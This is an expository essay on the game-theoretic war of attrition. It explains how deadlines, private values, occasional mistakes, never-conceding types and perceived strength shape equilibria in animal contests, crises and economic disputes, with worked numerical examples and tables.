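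A deadline makes more difference. Suppose Ann and Ben's contest has the same twelve-minute limit as the earlier example, and each has an even chance of winning if both remain at the end. With $10 at stake, Ann should again stay to the end from minute seven onwards, whatever Ben does. Ben's even chance of $5 is worth only $2.50, so staying to the end is not worthwhile for him until minute nine and a half. Ben should therefore leave if they reach minute seven. Just before minute seven, Ann needs to wait only a moment longer to win, so she will stay, and Ben should leave earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier moment, so Ben leaves at the start.

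It is still a Nash equilibrium for Ann to leave at once while Ben plans to wait until the deadline, but it is not subgame perfect, because Ben would leave if Ann did stay until minute seven. The deadline also removes the mixed equilibria. They could exist here only if waiting for the deadline became worthwhile for both players at exactly the same time. That would happen at minute seven if both valued the prize at $10, but for Ann and Ben the times are two and a half minutes apart.

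The length of the deadline does not matter. With a limit of a thousand minutes, the two points are still two and a half minutes apart. Some theorists have therefore used very distant deadlines to choose among equilibria. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that when an economic model has a fixed end date and stakes that do not shrink to nothing as it approaches, we should not expect a mixed equilibrium unless there is a special reason to think the two sides are alike. They give patent races and exit from an industry as cases where unequal returns eliminate the mixed equilibrium. Even two identical firms may have no mixed equilibrium if they suffer a sudden loss when time runs out, as in a model of oil exploration where a firm loses its lease if it has not drilled by a set date.

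Much of the literature has nevertheless focused on mixed equilibria, as Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) point out in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*.

### Why mistakes favour the side with more to gain

Biologists have usually asked which convention could evolve. Maynard Smith and Parker call a convention "common-sense" if the animal with more to gain stays and the other leaves, and "paradoxical" if the reverse happens. If the prize is worth 10 to one animal and 5 to the other, the paradoxical convention requires the second animal to be ready to spend more than 10 on it. The animal never has to do so while its rivals keep leaving, so the convention can be stable once established.

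Maynard Smith and Parker argued that a paradoxical convention, in which the animal with less to gain waits longer, would be hard to establish. They imagined a population that ignores the difference in value and plays the exponential mixture for the average value, 7.5. Every animal in it averages a payoff of zero. A mutant that waits twelve minutes when the prize is worth 10 to it, and leaves at once when it is worth 5, averages about +1. A paradoxical mutant that waits twelve minutes only when the prize is worth 5 averages about −1. So only the common-sense convention can invade. This argument assumes that the population starts without a convention. It might already have a paradoxical one if, say, owners once had more to gain than intruders but no longer do.

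Parker and Rubenstein (1981), in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, give a reason why the paradoxical convention should then break down. An animal's "reserve strategy", in their terms, is what it does if a fight occurs. If every animal keeps to the convention, no fights occur, so selection has no effect on how long an animal would persist in one. The reserve strategy can therefore drift, which can weaken the threat that supports the convention. Nalebuff and Riley similarly point out that, against an opponent that always leaves at once, a mutant that would give up after a minute does as well as one that would never give up.

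Occasional mistakes change this. Suppose an animal sometimes misjudges its role and fights when it should have left. In these fights, the prize is worth 10 to one animal and 5 to the other, but both think they are in the role that stays. An animal using its reserve strategy is equally likely to be either, so selection adjusts the strategy to the average value of 7.5, and animals come to give up at a rate of 1/7.5 per minute.

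Against a rival that gives up at this rate, an animal that correctly values the prize at 10 gains an average of 10/7.5, or about 1.33, from an extra minute that costs it 1. It should stay, even if the convention is for it to leave. An animal whose prize is worth 5 gains only about 0.67 from the same minute, so it should leave. The mistakes therefore undermine the paradoxical convention and support the common-sense one.

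The same reasoning applies when waiting costs the two sides different amounts. If the prize is worth V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> to them, and their costs per minute are K<sub>A</sub> and K<sub>B</sub>, Parker and Rubenstein find that A should fight and B should retreat when

V<sub>A</sub>/K<sub>A</sub> > V<sub>B</sub>/K<sub>B</sub>.

Each ratio is the number of minutes a side can fight before its losses equal the value of the prize. An owner that values its territory at 10 but loses 4 a minute has a ratio of 2.5. An intruder that values the territory at 5 and loses 1 a minute has a ratio of 5, so the owner should give way even though it values the territory more. Hammerstein and Parker (1981) developed the theory further in *The asymmetric war of attrition*, which appeared as a journal article in 1982. They also concluded that if contestants occasionally mistake their roles, only the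 common-sense outcome remains.

This result requires that mistakes happen but are rare, and that they sometimes lead an animal to fight when it should retreat. Apart from these mistakes, the animals must be able to tell which of them has the higher ratio. Costs must also build up gradually, so that selection can adjust how long an animal persists. In fights that risk sudden injury, mistakes do not always remove the paradox. Maynard Smith and Parker studied such fights between large and small animals that misjudged their relative size a third of the time. No paradoxical convention was stable if the larger animal always won, but one could be stable if it won only two fights in three and an injury cost between 2.3 and 18 times the value of the prize.

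The difference between the animals must also affect their payoffs. If the prize is worth 10 to both and their costs are equal, those that fight give up at a rate of 1/10, and the expected gain from another minute of waiting equals its cost. Mistakes then give neither label an advantage. Parker still doubts that animals settle contests by purely arbitrary labels. In his 2023 history with Grodwohl, he recalled that his intuition as a naturalist had been against the idea, and said he thought his work with Rubenstein had ruled it out for wars of attrition in which animals assess payoffs accurately. He accepted the proof that it could happen in Hawk–Dove contests.

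Parker and Rubenstein find that a convention that owners win can still survive if owners usually have the higher ratio, the two roles are fairly similar, and an intruder cannot tell when it would gain by breaking the convention. The result of Maynard Smith and Parker, and of Hammerstein and Parker, has a more basic limit because it assumes that everyone knows which contestant has more to gain. When that knowledge is imperfect, Nalebuff and Riley again find a continuum of equilibria.

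## What happens when each side knows only its own stakes?

Two birds that want the same food may not be able to tell which of them is hungrier. Grodwohl and Parker recount that Parker, who had watched male dung flies fight over females, doubted from the start that food, a mate or a territory was worth the same to every contestant.

In early 1975 Tim Bishop, a mathematics student, heard Maynard Smith lecture on the exponential mixture at a conference. Bishop's supervisor, Chris Cannings, thought the informal proof needed a more formal treatment, and this became the subject of Bishop's doctorate. In 1978 the three published *The War of Attrition with Random Rewards*, which gives each contestant a *private value*. Each side knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only how likely each possible value is for its rival.

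### One best time for each value

When both sides value the prize at v, a rival's concession rate of 1/v makes all waiting times equally good. No single rate does this for contestants with different values. If Ben concedes at a rate of 0.2 per minute, another minute costs Ann $1 and brings her $1.20 on average if the prize is worth $6 to her, or $0.80 if it is worth $4. She should stay in the first case and leave in the second. She would be indifferent only if the prize were worth $5 to her.

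A contestant with a private value therefore does not need to randomise. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, show that each value has a single best concession time, and that a contestant with a higher value never concedes earlier than one with a lower value. Ann's behaviour looks random to Ben only because he does not know her value.

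To find the best times to concede, let F(z) be the probability that a contestant's value is z or less, and f(z) the density of that value. The two contestants' values are independent draws from this distribution. Suppose a contestant with value z concedes at time T(z), where T rises with z.

Ann's value is x. Suppose the contest has reached T(z), the moment at which a rival with value z would leave. Ben is still there, so his value must be at least z. If Ann stays until T(z + δ), for some tiny δ, she wins if Ben's value lies between z and z + δ. Given that it is at least z, the probability of this is δf(z) / [1 − F(z)]. The extra wait costs her δT′(z), where T′(z) is the rate at which waiting times rise with value. She should leave when z reaches her own value, so the gain and the cost must be equal there:

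T′(x) = x f(x) / [1 − F(x)].

A contestant with the lowest possible value, L, leaves at once, because every rival would outlast it. Adding up the steps from L to x gives

T(x) = ∫ z f(z) / [1 − F(z)] dz, with z running from L to x.

The fraction f(z) / [1 − F(z)] is a hazard rate over values instead of time. It gives the chance that Ben's value is just above z, given that it is not below z. Where this chance is high, staying a little longer is likely to win the prize, so the wait must be long enough to deter a contestant with value z from staying. The fraction is therefore multiplied by z, the value of the contestant about to leave, rather than by Ann's own value.

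The formula also shows why Ann should not leave earlier or later. While z is below x, each step costs her z f(z) / [1 − F(z)] per unit of value, which is less than her gain of x f(z) / [1 − F(z)]. Once z passes x, the cost exceeds the gain.

### A contest with values between zero and ten

In the simplest example, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so F(z) = z and f(z) = 1. The concession time is then

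T(x) = ∫₀ˣ z / (1 − z) dz = −x − ln(1 − x).

Suppose Ann and Ben each value the prize at between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely, and waiting still costs $1 a minute. The times and payoffs are then ten times as large as when values range from 0 to 1.

| Value of the prize | Planned wait (minutes) | Chance of winning | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.23 | 20% | $0.20 |
| $5 | 1.93 | 50% | $1.25 |
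| $8 | 8.09 | 80% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 14.03 | 90% | $4.05 |

Contestants with low values leave almost at once, while those with values above about 0.80 on the original scale, or $7.97 here, are willing to spend more than the prize is worth to them. If Ann's value is $9, she should still be willing to stay at minute nine. Rivals who leave at that point have values of about $8.20, and the chance that Ben is about to leave gives her an expected gain of about $1.10 per minute. She reaches her limit only if Ben's value is above $9, which happens in one contest in ten. In about 4 per cent of all contests, both values are above $7.97 and the loser spends more than the prize was worth to them.

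The average gain follows from the chance of winning. If Ann's value rises by one cent, her average gain rises by one cent times her chance of winning. (She may also wait slightly longer, but near her best time this makes almost no difference.) A contestant with the lowest value gains nothing, so a contestant with value x gains

∫ F(z) dz, with z again running from L to x.

On the scale from 0 to 1 this is x²/2. Averaged over all values, the gain is 1/6, and the average length of a contest is also 1/6. On average, Ann and Ben each gain $1.67 and their contest lasts 1.67 minutes.

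If both instead knew that the prize was worth $5 to each, on average their contest would last two and a half minutes and neither would gain anything. With private values, Ann gains because her rival may value the prize less than she does and so leave early.

The contest is still wasteful. If Ann and Ben tossed a coin instead, each would gain $2.50 on average. Waiting awards the prize to the one who values it more, which raises its average worth to the winner from $5 to $6.67, but they spend $3.33 between them on waiting.

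### What each side learns by waiting

When values are private, the longer a rival stays, the more evidence there is that he values the prize highly. Staying gives no such evidence when both sides already know a common value. At the start, Ann expects Ben's value to be $5 on average. If he is still there after 1.93 minutes, his value must be above $5, and she expects it to be $7.50 on average. After 8.09 minutes, it must be above $8, and the average rises to $9.

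The remaining contestants are also less likely to leave in any given minute. When contestants with value y are leaving, a rival's hazard rate is 1/y, because at that rate a contestant with value y is indifferent between staying and leaving. In the example, the hazard rate falls from 0.2 per minute when contestants who value the prize at $5 are leaving to 0.125 when those who value it at $8 are. A falling hazard rate is therefore consistent with private values, but also with a known prize and a cost per minute that falls over time.

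John Riley's 1980 paper *Strong Evolutionary Equilibrium and the War of Attrition* includes an example in which contestants' values for the prize have an exponential distribution. If the average value is $5, the hazard rate along the scale of values is always 1/5 per dollar, and in the symmetric equilibrium a contestant with value x concedes after x²/10 minutes. A contestant who values the prize at $5 waits two and a half minutes, and one who values it at $10 waits ten. About 14 per cent of contestants value the prize above $10, and they plan to spend more than it is worth to them. Riley used this example to show that asymmetric equilibria also exist, in which one side is more aggressive than the other even though their values come from the same distribution.

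The randomness in Maynard Smith's original game can also arise from private values that hardly differ. Suppose values lie between $9.90 and $10.10, with every amount equally likely. A contestant who values the prize at $10.00 waits 6.9 minutes, and one who values it at $10.05 waits 13.9 minutes. When all values are close to v, a contestant whose value is higher than a share F of the population waits about −v ln(1 − F). Waiting times then almost exactly follow an exponential distribution with mean v, a convergence Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber pointed out in 1985. An observer who sees this distribution therefore cannot conclude that anyone is randomising, because each contestant may be following a fixed rule based on tiny differences that nobody else can see. The average gain shrinks with these differences and is about three cents in this example.

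Much the same analysis applies if contestants value the prize equally but have different private costs of waiting, because their behavior depends on the ratio of value to cost. The analysis is harder if each side's information would help the other judge what the prize is worth, as when two firms have separately estimated the size of the same market. *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) gives conditions under which, even when high estimates tend to go together, there is still a symmetric equilibrium in which contestants with higher estimates wait longer before conceding.

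### A dispute over stability

Bishop, Cannings and Maynard Smith concluded that the private-value strategy is an ESS. They divided the possible values into a finite number of classes and then made the classes progressively finer. Metzger (2011), in *Invader Strategies in the War of Attrition with Private Information*, reaches the same result more directly. Each value has only one best concession time, so a mutant that uses any other does strictly worse against the population. The strategy therefore meets the first condition for an ESS, and the second condition, which applies only to ties, is not needed.

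Metzger argues, however, that being an ESS is not enough when strategies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. An ESS resists a few mutants, even if they behave very differently, but it may not resist a slight change in the behaviour of the whole population. Metzger points out that a few newcomers could have the same effect as such a change, even though it seems unlikely that every animal would change at once. If the newcomers value the prize differently from the residents, they change the distribution of values, which also changes the residents' equilibrium concession times. Until the residents adapt, they are all slightly out of equilibrium.

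For some values, selection moves waiting times further from equilibrium. Suppose animals with low values wait slightly too long and animals with high values leave slightly too soon. At some value in between, animals wait the right amount of time, but around that point waiting times rise too slowly with value. Rivals with values near that point therefore leave in quicker succession than they would in equilibrium, so animals there do better by waiting a little longer. Those with values just below that point already wait too long, and selection makes them wait even longer.

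Metzger shows that such a change exists however little the values vary, and that it can be arbitrarily small. The private-value equilibrium therefore fails two stricter tests of stability. One requires a strategy to do better than any similar strategy when the rest of the population has adopted that similar strategy. The other, continuous stability, requires selection to favour moving towards the equilibrium whenever the population is slightly away from it. The exponential mixture for a known common value passes the strictest test Metzger considers.

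The 1978 result still holds against rare mutants. How much the stricter tests matter depends partly on how many values are affected, and Metzger's calculations of this changed. In the 2011 draft, the range of affected values shrinks as the population approaches equilibrium. In the published version, *Invader strategies in the war of attrition with private information*, Metzger (2014) reports that the range grows and concludes that the equilibrium is "indeed unstable" when rare mutations change animals' values. But these tests consider only the direction of selection at a given moment, so they do not show how far waiting times would drift or whether they would return. The objection is also weaker for people who can work out their best reply, because in equilibrium none of them has a reason to change.

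### Does better information shorten contests?

So far, we have assumed that contestants know exactly what the prize is worth to them. But a government may have only a rough idea of what a disputed territory would be worth after the cost of holding it. If the government cares only about its average payoff, it should act on its best estimate.

Poor information makes estimates cluster around the average. If Ann and Ben know only that the prize is worth between $0 and $10 to each, both estimate $5, and they play the contest with a known common value. If each then learns their own value but not the other's, they play the private-value contest. This better information cuts the average length from 2.5 minutes to 1.67.

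In this example, private information shortens the contest without making either side more cautious on average. Each side plans to wait five minutes on average, whether both are known to value the prize at $5 or each knows only its own estimate, drawn evenly from $0 to $10. But the contest ends at the shorter of the two planned waits. If waiting costs each side $1 a minute, the average length in minutes in the symmetric equilibrium is half the average of the lower estimate in dollars. That is 2.5 minutes when both estimates are $5. When the estimates are spread from $0 to $10, the lower one averages $3.33, so the contest lasts about 1.67 minutes on average.

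In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) ask whether better information also helps when the danger is a sudden disaster, such as a crisis turning into nuclear war. In their model, two parties escalate until one concedes or disaster strikes at a random point that neither can foresee. The party that concedes receives 1, and the other receives 1 plus its private benefit from winning. If disaster comes first, both receive nothing.

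This is a war of attrition in which the cost of waiting is the risk of losing the safe payoff of 1. If we choose units of time so that disaster strikes at a rate of 1, the cost per unit of time is also 1, and the formula for T(x) applies unchanged. The probability that disaster has not struck by time t is exp(−t).

Suppose both benefits are known to be 1/2. Each party concedes at a rate of 2, so the combined rate of concession is 4. Disaster arrives at a rate of 1. The probability that a concession comes first is therefore 4/5, or 0.80. If both benefits are known to be v, this probability is 2/(2 + v).

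Now suppose each party knows its own benefit, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The party with the lower benefit, x, concedes first, at time −x − ln(1 − x). The chance of avoiding disaster until then is (1 − x)eˣ. The lower of the two benefits has density 2(1 − x), so the probability of settlement is

∫₀¹ 2(1 − x)² eˣ dx = 4e − 10 ≈ 0.87.

The average benefit is 1/2 in both cases, but the risk of disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent. The effect is larger when more is at stake. If benefits range from 0 to 10, knowing one's own benefit exactly raises the chance of settlement from 29 per cent to 53 per cent.

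Sorokin and Winter prove that better information makes disaster less likely whenever both parties' information improves equally and their benefits are independent. Some parties learn that they have a lot to gain and hold out longer, but others learn that they have little to gain and concede sooner, and one concession is enough to end the confrontation. This intuition alone doesn't prove the result, because a new distribution of estimates also changes how long a party with any given estimate should wait, but the result holds even after these adjustments. Both parties' average payoffs also rise, partly because there are fewer disasters and partly because the party with more to gain wins.

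Higher stakes, by contrast, make settlement less likely. If F(x) changes from x to x², low benefits become less likely and the average benefit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of settlement then falls from 0.87 to 0.81. Each party's average payoff also falls, from about 1.15 to 1.12, even though winning is worth more on average.

In this model, making disaster less likely at each stage of escalation does not reduce the total risk. If the risk per day halves throughout, the parties hold out twice as long and run the same total risk. Barry Nalebuff found a similar result in a 1986 model of nuclear brinkmanship. Hotlines and better early warning may still be valuable for other reasons, such as making a disaster less severe.

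### When only one side learns more

If two parties start with equally good information and one learns slightly more about its own stakes, the chance of settlement still rises. For a very small improvement, the effect is half that of improving both parties' information by the same amount. Sorokin and Winter prove this only for small changes, under some conditions on the distribution of benefits. They do not know whether a large one-sided improvement could leave the chance of settlement lower than at the start, but their numerical searches found no such case.

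The result also depends on the parties starting out alike. Suppose both have benefits between 0 and 1, but one knows its benefit exactly while the other's estimates of its own benefit are nearly all close to 1/2. In the equilibrium that Sorokin and Winter select, the poorly informed party gives up almost immediately against most opponents, and the probability of settlement is 0.99999. Better information makes that party more willing to resist, which can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter also do not claim that improving one party's information makes either party better off, since it also affects who wins.

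In all these comparisons, what each party learns remains private. If both values were public, Ann and Ben would be back in the contest with known values, where the outcome depends on which equilibrium they play. If the one with the lower value left at once, each would gain $3.33 on average when values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, twice the gain with private values. If they both randomised and neither conceded at the start, they would gain nothing on average.

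The model also assumes that the parties' information is fixed before the contest starts. A party that expects to learn more during a crisis might wait for the news, which would make it a different game. People also do not always want to know their own stakes. Morath (2011) studied a war of attrition in which people wait for someone else to volunteer to provide something that benefits them all. With a time limit, they may prefer not to find out how much volunteering would cost them. If the limit is short enough, perhaps only one of them finds out in equilibrium, but if it is long, each does better by finding out, whatever the others do.

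## Why does the game have so many equilibria, and can one be singled out?

In the private-value contest of the last section, Ann and Ben followed the same rule, so either would wait 1.93 minutes for a prize worth $5. But the game doesn't force them to behave alike. Nalebuff and Riley proved in 1985 that even when both sides' values come from the same distribution, there is a continuum of equilibria. In all but one, one side is more aggressive than the other. The contestants need only a label, such as a visible difference in age, to know which part to play.

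### A bold side and a timid side

Let a(t) be the value at which Ann would concede at time t, and b(t) the value at which Ben would. Both rise with time, because contestants with low values leave first. As before, F is the distribution of values and f its density. At time t, Ben's side is conceding at the rate f(b)b′ / [1 − F(b)], where b′ is the speed at which b is rising. If Ann's value is a, she is ready to leave when this rate multiplied by a equals her cost of 1 per minute. The same holds for Ben, which gives a pair of equations:

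a f(b) b′ / [1 − F(b)] = 1

b f(a) a′ / [1 − F(a)] = 1.

Dividing one by the other removes time and leaves a relation between the two values:

f(b) / (b[1 − F(b)]) db = f(a) / (a[1 − F(a)]) da.

If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, this integrates to

b / (1 − b) = γ a / (1 − a),

where γ can be any positive number. When γ is 1, a and b are always equal and we have the symmetric equilibrium. When γ is 2, Ben would already leave with a value of 0.67 at the moment when Ann would leave with a value of 0.5. Putting this relation back into the pair of equations gives the planned waits of a contestant with value x:

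T(x) = −ln(1 − x²) for Ann, and

T(x) = 2 ln(1 − x/2) − ln(1 − x) for Ben.

With a value of 0.5, Ann waits about 0.29 and Ben about 0.12, compared with 0.19 for both in the symmetric equilibrium. The table shows the case where values range from $0 to $10 and waiting costs $1 a minute.

| γ | Ann's wait if her value is $5 (minutes) | Ben's wait if his value is $5 (minutes) | Chance that Ann wins | Average length (minutes) | Ann's average gain | Ben's average gain |
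|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 50% | 1.67 | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 1.18 | 61% | 1.59 | $2.27 | $1.14 |
| 10 | 5.04 | 0.29 | 83% | 1.01 | $3.63 | $0.36 |
| 100 | 6.54 | 0.03 | 96% | 0.28 | $4.68 | $0.05 |

Ann is willing to wait because Ben is likely to leave soon, and Ben leaves soon because Ann is likely to stay. Their combined payoff is higher when γ is large because they waste less on waiting, even though the prize goes more often to the player who values it less.

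These equilibria are also evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith's sense, for the same reason as the symmetric one. Nalebuff and Riley suggested such equilibria could explain pecking orders. The dominant animals would nearly always win, but occasionally a subordinate that badly needed the prize would fight seriously. More speculatively, they imagined two colour types of a bird species that meet at a boundary, where each aggressively defends a different level of the trees. Both types would fight less, and selection could then begin to separate them into two species.

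### The missing condition

Such a pair of equations has many solutions, and we need conditions at the start and end of the contest to choose among them. At the start, Ann and Ben cannot both have a positive chance of conceding at time zero. At the end, both sides must run out of contestants at the same moment, because nobody should keep waiting for a rival who will never leave.

The condition at the end does not single out an equilibrium, because a contestant's planned wait grows without limit as the contestant's value approaches the maximum. In the uniform example, a/(1 − a) and b/(1 − b) both go to infinity whatever γ is. The condition at the start does not single one out either, because all the solutions begin with a and b at zero. The equations make the values rise infinitely fast there, and infinitely many paths lead away from that point.

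Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero sort the resulting equilibria into two kinds. They define a "hazard potential", Λ(x), as the integral of f(z) / (z[1 − F(z)]) from a fixed point to x. Every equilibrium satisfies Λ(b) = Λ(a) + C for some constant C, whose meaning depends on how Λ behaves near the lowest possible value.

If Λ falls to minus infinity there, as it does when values are spread evenly from zero, nobody with a positive value concedes at time zero. The constant then determines only how aggressive one side is relative to the other. The same is true of Riley's exponential example. In the symmetric equilibrium, a player who values the prize at x waits x²/10 minutes. In another equilibrium, Ann waits x²/5 minutes and Ben x²/20, so Ann waits four times as long as Ben would for a prize of the same value.

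If Λ stays finite at the lowest value, the constant determines what share of contestants on one side concede immediately. Suppose values are spread evenly between $10 and $20. Ann's value a is then paired with Ben's value b by b/(20 − b) = γa/(20 − a). When γ is 2, Ann's lowest value, $10, is paired with $13.33 for Ben, so Ben leaves immediately if his value is below $13.33, which happens a third of the time. Other values of γ give any share from none to nearly all.

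Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero describe the uncertainty about relative aggressiveness as a coordination failure, since the players must agree on who fights harder. When the share conceding at once is undetermined, they attribute the multiple equilibria to different expectations about how the contest will begin. Nalebuff and Riley drew the same mathematical distinction in 1985 and also covered contests in which the two sides' values come from different distributions. For example, if Λ falls to minus infinity for Ann's distribution but not for Ben's, Ann has a positive chance of conceding at time zero in every equilibrium.

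### Three ways to make threats costly

A player loses little by planning to wait a very long time if the rival will almost certainly leave first, which is why the game can support such lopsided behaviour. Theorists have found three small changes to the rules that penalise extreme plans, and each supplies the missing condition at the end of the game.

One is to suppose that a contestant might be a *never-conceding type*. Nalebuff and Riley imagined an animal that becomes enraged once a fight starts and is then willing to fight to the death. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a 1 per cent chance of being this type, and that their values otherwise lie between $0 and $10. In the symmetric equilibrium, an ordinary contestant now gives up within 36.5 minutes. A rival still there at that point must be a never-conceding type, so there is no reason to stay.

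To see why the lopsided equilibria disappear, return to the scale from 0 to 1. The relation between the two sides is now

b / (1 − 0.99b) = γ a / (1 − 0.99a).

If γ is 2, every ordinary Ben has conceded by the time Ann's side has reached 0.99, or $9.90. Any ordinary Ann with a higher value would then know that Ben will never concede, and would leave at once. But if Ben expected this, he would stay a moment longer for the chance to win, so the plans do not form an equilibrium. The two sides run out of ordinary contestants together only when γ is 1, however small the chance of a never-conceding type. Letting that chance shrink to zero therefore leaves the symmetric equilibrium. Sorokin and Winter chose their equilibria in this way when they compared the effects of better information. In Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's model of market exit, the never-conceding types are firms that would be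 profitable even with a competitor.

The argument assumes that both sides are equally likely to be types that never concede. If Ann is twice as likely as Ben to be one, and both probabilities are tiny, the same calculation selects the equilibrium in which γ is 2. If she is a hundred times as likely, it selects the one in which γ is 100. When the two sides' values come from the same distribution, we therefore have to ask who is more likely to be irrationally stubborn instead of who is expected to fight harder, and the result is symmetric because the theorist has assumed that both are equally likely to be stubborn.

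A different change makes the winner pay for part of the planned wait that turned out to be unnecessary. Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, study contests in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two concession times. If Ann's own plan has a weight of 1 per cent, being prepared to wait an hour costs her 60 cents even if Ben leaves at once. They prove that there is a unique equilibrium for any positive weight on the winner's own plan, even if the two sides' values have different distributions. The longest planned wait becomes infinite only when the weight is exactly zero, and the condition at the end then no longer singles out one equilibrium. If the distributions are identical, letting the weight shrink to zero also selects the symmetric equilibrium.

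Amann and Leininger also think the change is realistic, because the winner is still fully engaged in the contest when the loser gives up and so should pay a little more than the loser. This justifies some extra cost, but not obviously one that grows with how much longer the winner had been prepared to stay. In Myatt's interpretation the extra cost does grow in this way, because there is a small probability that the winner fails to notice the rival has left and stays as long as planned.

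The remaining device is a deadline, after which each side again has an even chance of the prize if both have stayed. Someone who is just willing to stay to the end must value the prize at twice the cost of the remaining wait. That value is the same for Ann and Ben, so both sides must have reached the same value at the last moment when anyone leaves before the deadline, which fixes γ. Only someone who values the prize enough to stay until the end can then credibly threaten to do so. Myatt assumes here that values have no upper limit, so there is always some chance that a contestant is willing to stay, however distant the deadline.

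### A correction about unlimited values

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that never-conceding types and partial payment by the winner are mathematically equivalent ways of selecting an equilibrium. Both give the same relation between a and b if the probability of a never-conceding type equals the weight on the winner's own plan.

These devices select a unique equilibrium for all distributions of values, according to an author note in the paper's last appendix. The note retracts the abstract's claim that they do so only if values have an upper limit, and with it the advice that theorists who apply the model choose distributions with such a limit. It adds that the abstract, introduction and conclusion should be revised, but the abstract posted in March 2026 contains the uncorrected claim.

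The note is right about the main point, because even contestants with enormous values will not wait for ever if their rival might never concede. In the exponential example with an average value of $5, a 1 per cent chance of such a rival means that no ordinary contestant plans to wait more than about 61 minutes in the symmetric equilibrium. Both sides can therefore run out of ordinary contestants at the same finite time. Myatt had already found unique equilibria for exponential and normal distributions, neither of which has an upper limit. What still holds from the 2026 paper is its explanation of why the original game has many equilibria.

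### When one side looks weaker

When the two sides differ, the same devices usually select a very unequal equilibrium. In the simplest case, Ann is known to value the prize at $10 and Ben at $5. The indifference conditions did not determine how likely either was to concede at time zero. Now suppose that each has a 1 per cent chance of being a type that never concedes.

To keep Ben indifferent, Ann must concede at a rate of 1/5 per minute. After 23 minutes, the chance that she is still there has fallen to 1 per cent, and she remains only if she is the type that never concedes. The chance that Ben is still there must reach 1 per cent at the same moment. But Ben concedes at only 1/10 per minute, so over 23 minutes his chance of still being there falls only by a factor of ten. It must therefore start at 10 per cent, so Ben must concede at time zero with probability 90 per cent. If never-conceding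 types are only one in 10,000, that probability rises to 99 per cent. This is how Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson's argument for immediate concession by the weaker side works.

In *Instant Exit from the War of Attrition*, Myatt (1999) studied the case where values are private, so that Ben might want the prize more than Ann does. He added a small chance of "craziness" and showed that, as this chance approaches zero, the side perceived to be weaker concedes almost at once, whatever its actual value. In the 2005 version, he reached the same conclusion with all three devices.

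Ben typically counts as "weaker" in Myatt's sense if the probability that Ann values the prize above a given level, divided by the same probability for Ben, grows without limit as that level rises. Formally, Myatt requires Ann's hazard rate over values to stay below Ben's by at least some fixed amount in the upper tail, or her highest possible value to exceed his. Only the very highest values matter, because only contestants who hold them can credibly threaten to fight for a very long time.

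Being less predictable can therefore make a side stronger. Suppose Ann's value for the prize is normally distributed with an average of $8 and a standard deviation of $3, while Ben's has an average of $10 and a standard deviation of $2. Ben probably values the prize more, but Ann is the stronger side because she is more likely to have an extremely high value. Myatt (2025), in the published paper *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, likewise concludes that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. This also explains why the poorly informed party in Sorokin and Winter's example, which could hardly ever have a strong reason to fight, gave up so quickly.

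### How small must the change be?

Instant concession is the limit as the chance of never-conceding types goes to zero, and Myatt's calculations show that outcomes can differ substantially from it even when that chance is small. Suppose that Ann's value is uniformly distributed between $0 and $10, and Ben's between $0 and $8. If Ben's value is $4, there is a 40 per cent chance that he values the prize more than Ann does. With a 1 per cent chance of never-conceding types, he wins 24 per cent of the time against an ordinary Ann. He wins 15 per cent of the time if that chance is one in a thousand, and 3 per cent if it is one in a million.

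Deadlines have a similarly gradual effect. Take exponential distributions in which Ann's average value is $10 and Ben's is $6.67. If b and a are again the values at which the two sides concede at the same moment, the equilibrium with a deadline satisfies

b = V^(1/3) a^(2/3),

where V is the value at which a contestant becomes willing to stay to the end. As the deadline moves further away, V rises without limit. For any given a, b therefore rises too, so Ben leaves earlier and earlier relative to Ann. But the exponent of 1/3 makes this happen slowly. The table gives Ben's chance of winning if his value is $4.62, the median for his side. The chance that he actually values the prize more than Ann does is 37 per cent.

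| Deadline | Chance that Ben wins | Average length of all contests (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 15% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 8% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 minutes (about a week) | 5% | 0.8 |
| 100,000 minutes (about ten weeks) | 3% | 0.5 |

For comparison, if both sides had an average value of $6.67 and there were no deadline, a contest in the symmetric equilibrium would last 1.67 minutes on average. A contest with a 100-minute deadline is hardly shorter, even though the deadline greatly reduces Ben's chance of winning. Extending the deadline a thousandfold cuts the average length by only about two-thirds.

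If the two sides' distributions have the same upper limit, neither side is stronger in Myatt's sense. Suppose Ann's value is between $5 and $10 and Ben's is between $2 and $10. As the change to the rules shrinks to zero, Ben concedes at time zero only if his value is below about $3.85, which happens 23 per cent of the time. If he stays, both sides fight, and Ben waits longer than Ann would with the same value. One reason is that Ann, having seen him stay, thinks he is more likely to be a type that never concedes. Myatt accepts that fighting occurs here, but thinks exactly equal upper limits are a special case.

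### Can the game still explain delay?

If the weaker side leaves almost at once, the war of attrition does not easily explain the long strikes and political deadlocks that economists use it to study. Many of these applications assume the two sides are alike and pick the symmetric equilibrium. Myatt argues that this is justified only if the sides are exceptionally similar. Otherwise, even a small difference in how they are perceived can decide who wins, and the prize may go to the side that values it less. Each side would then have good reason to spend money on looking strong.

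In some settings, however, a quick end is what needs explaining. Gordon Tullock noticed that people who lobby for political favours seem to spend little compared with the value of the favours. In a symmetric contest with known values, the contestants' combined spending should, on average, equal the value of the prize. Riley showed that when values are known, differences between contestants can greatly reduce this spending, and Myatt's result extends the explanation to private values.

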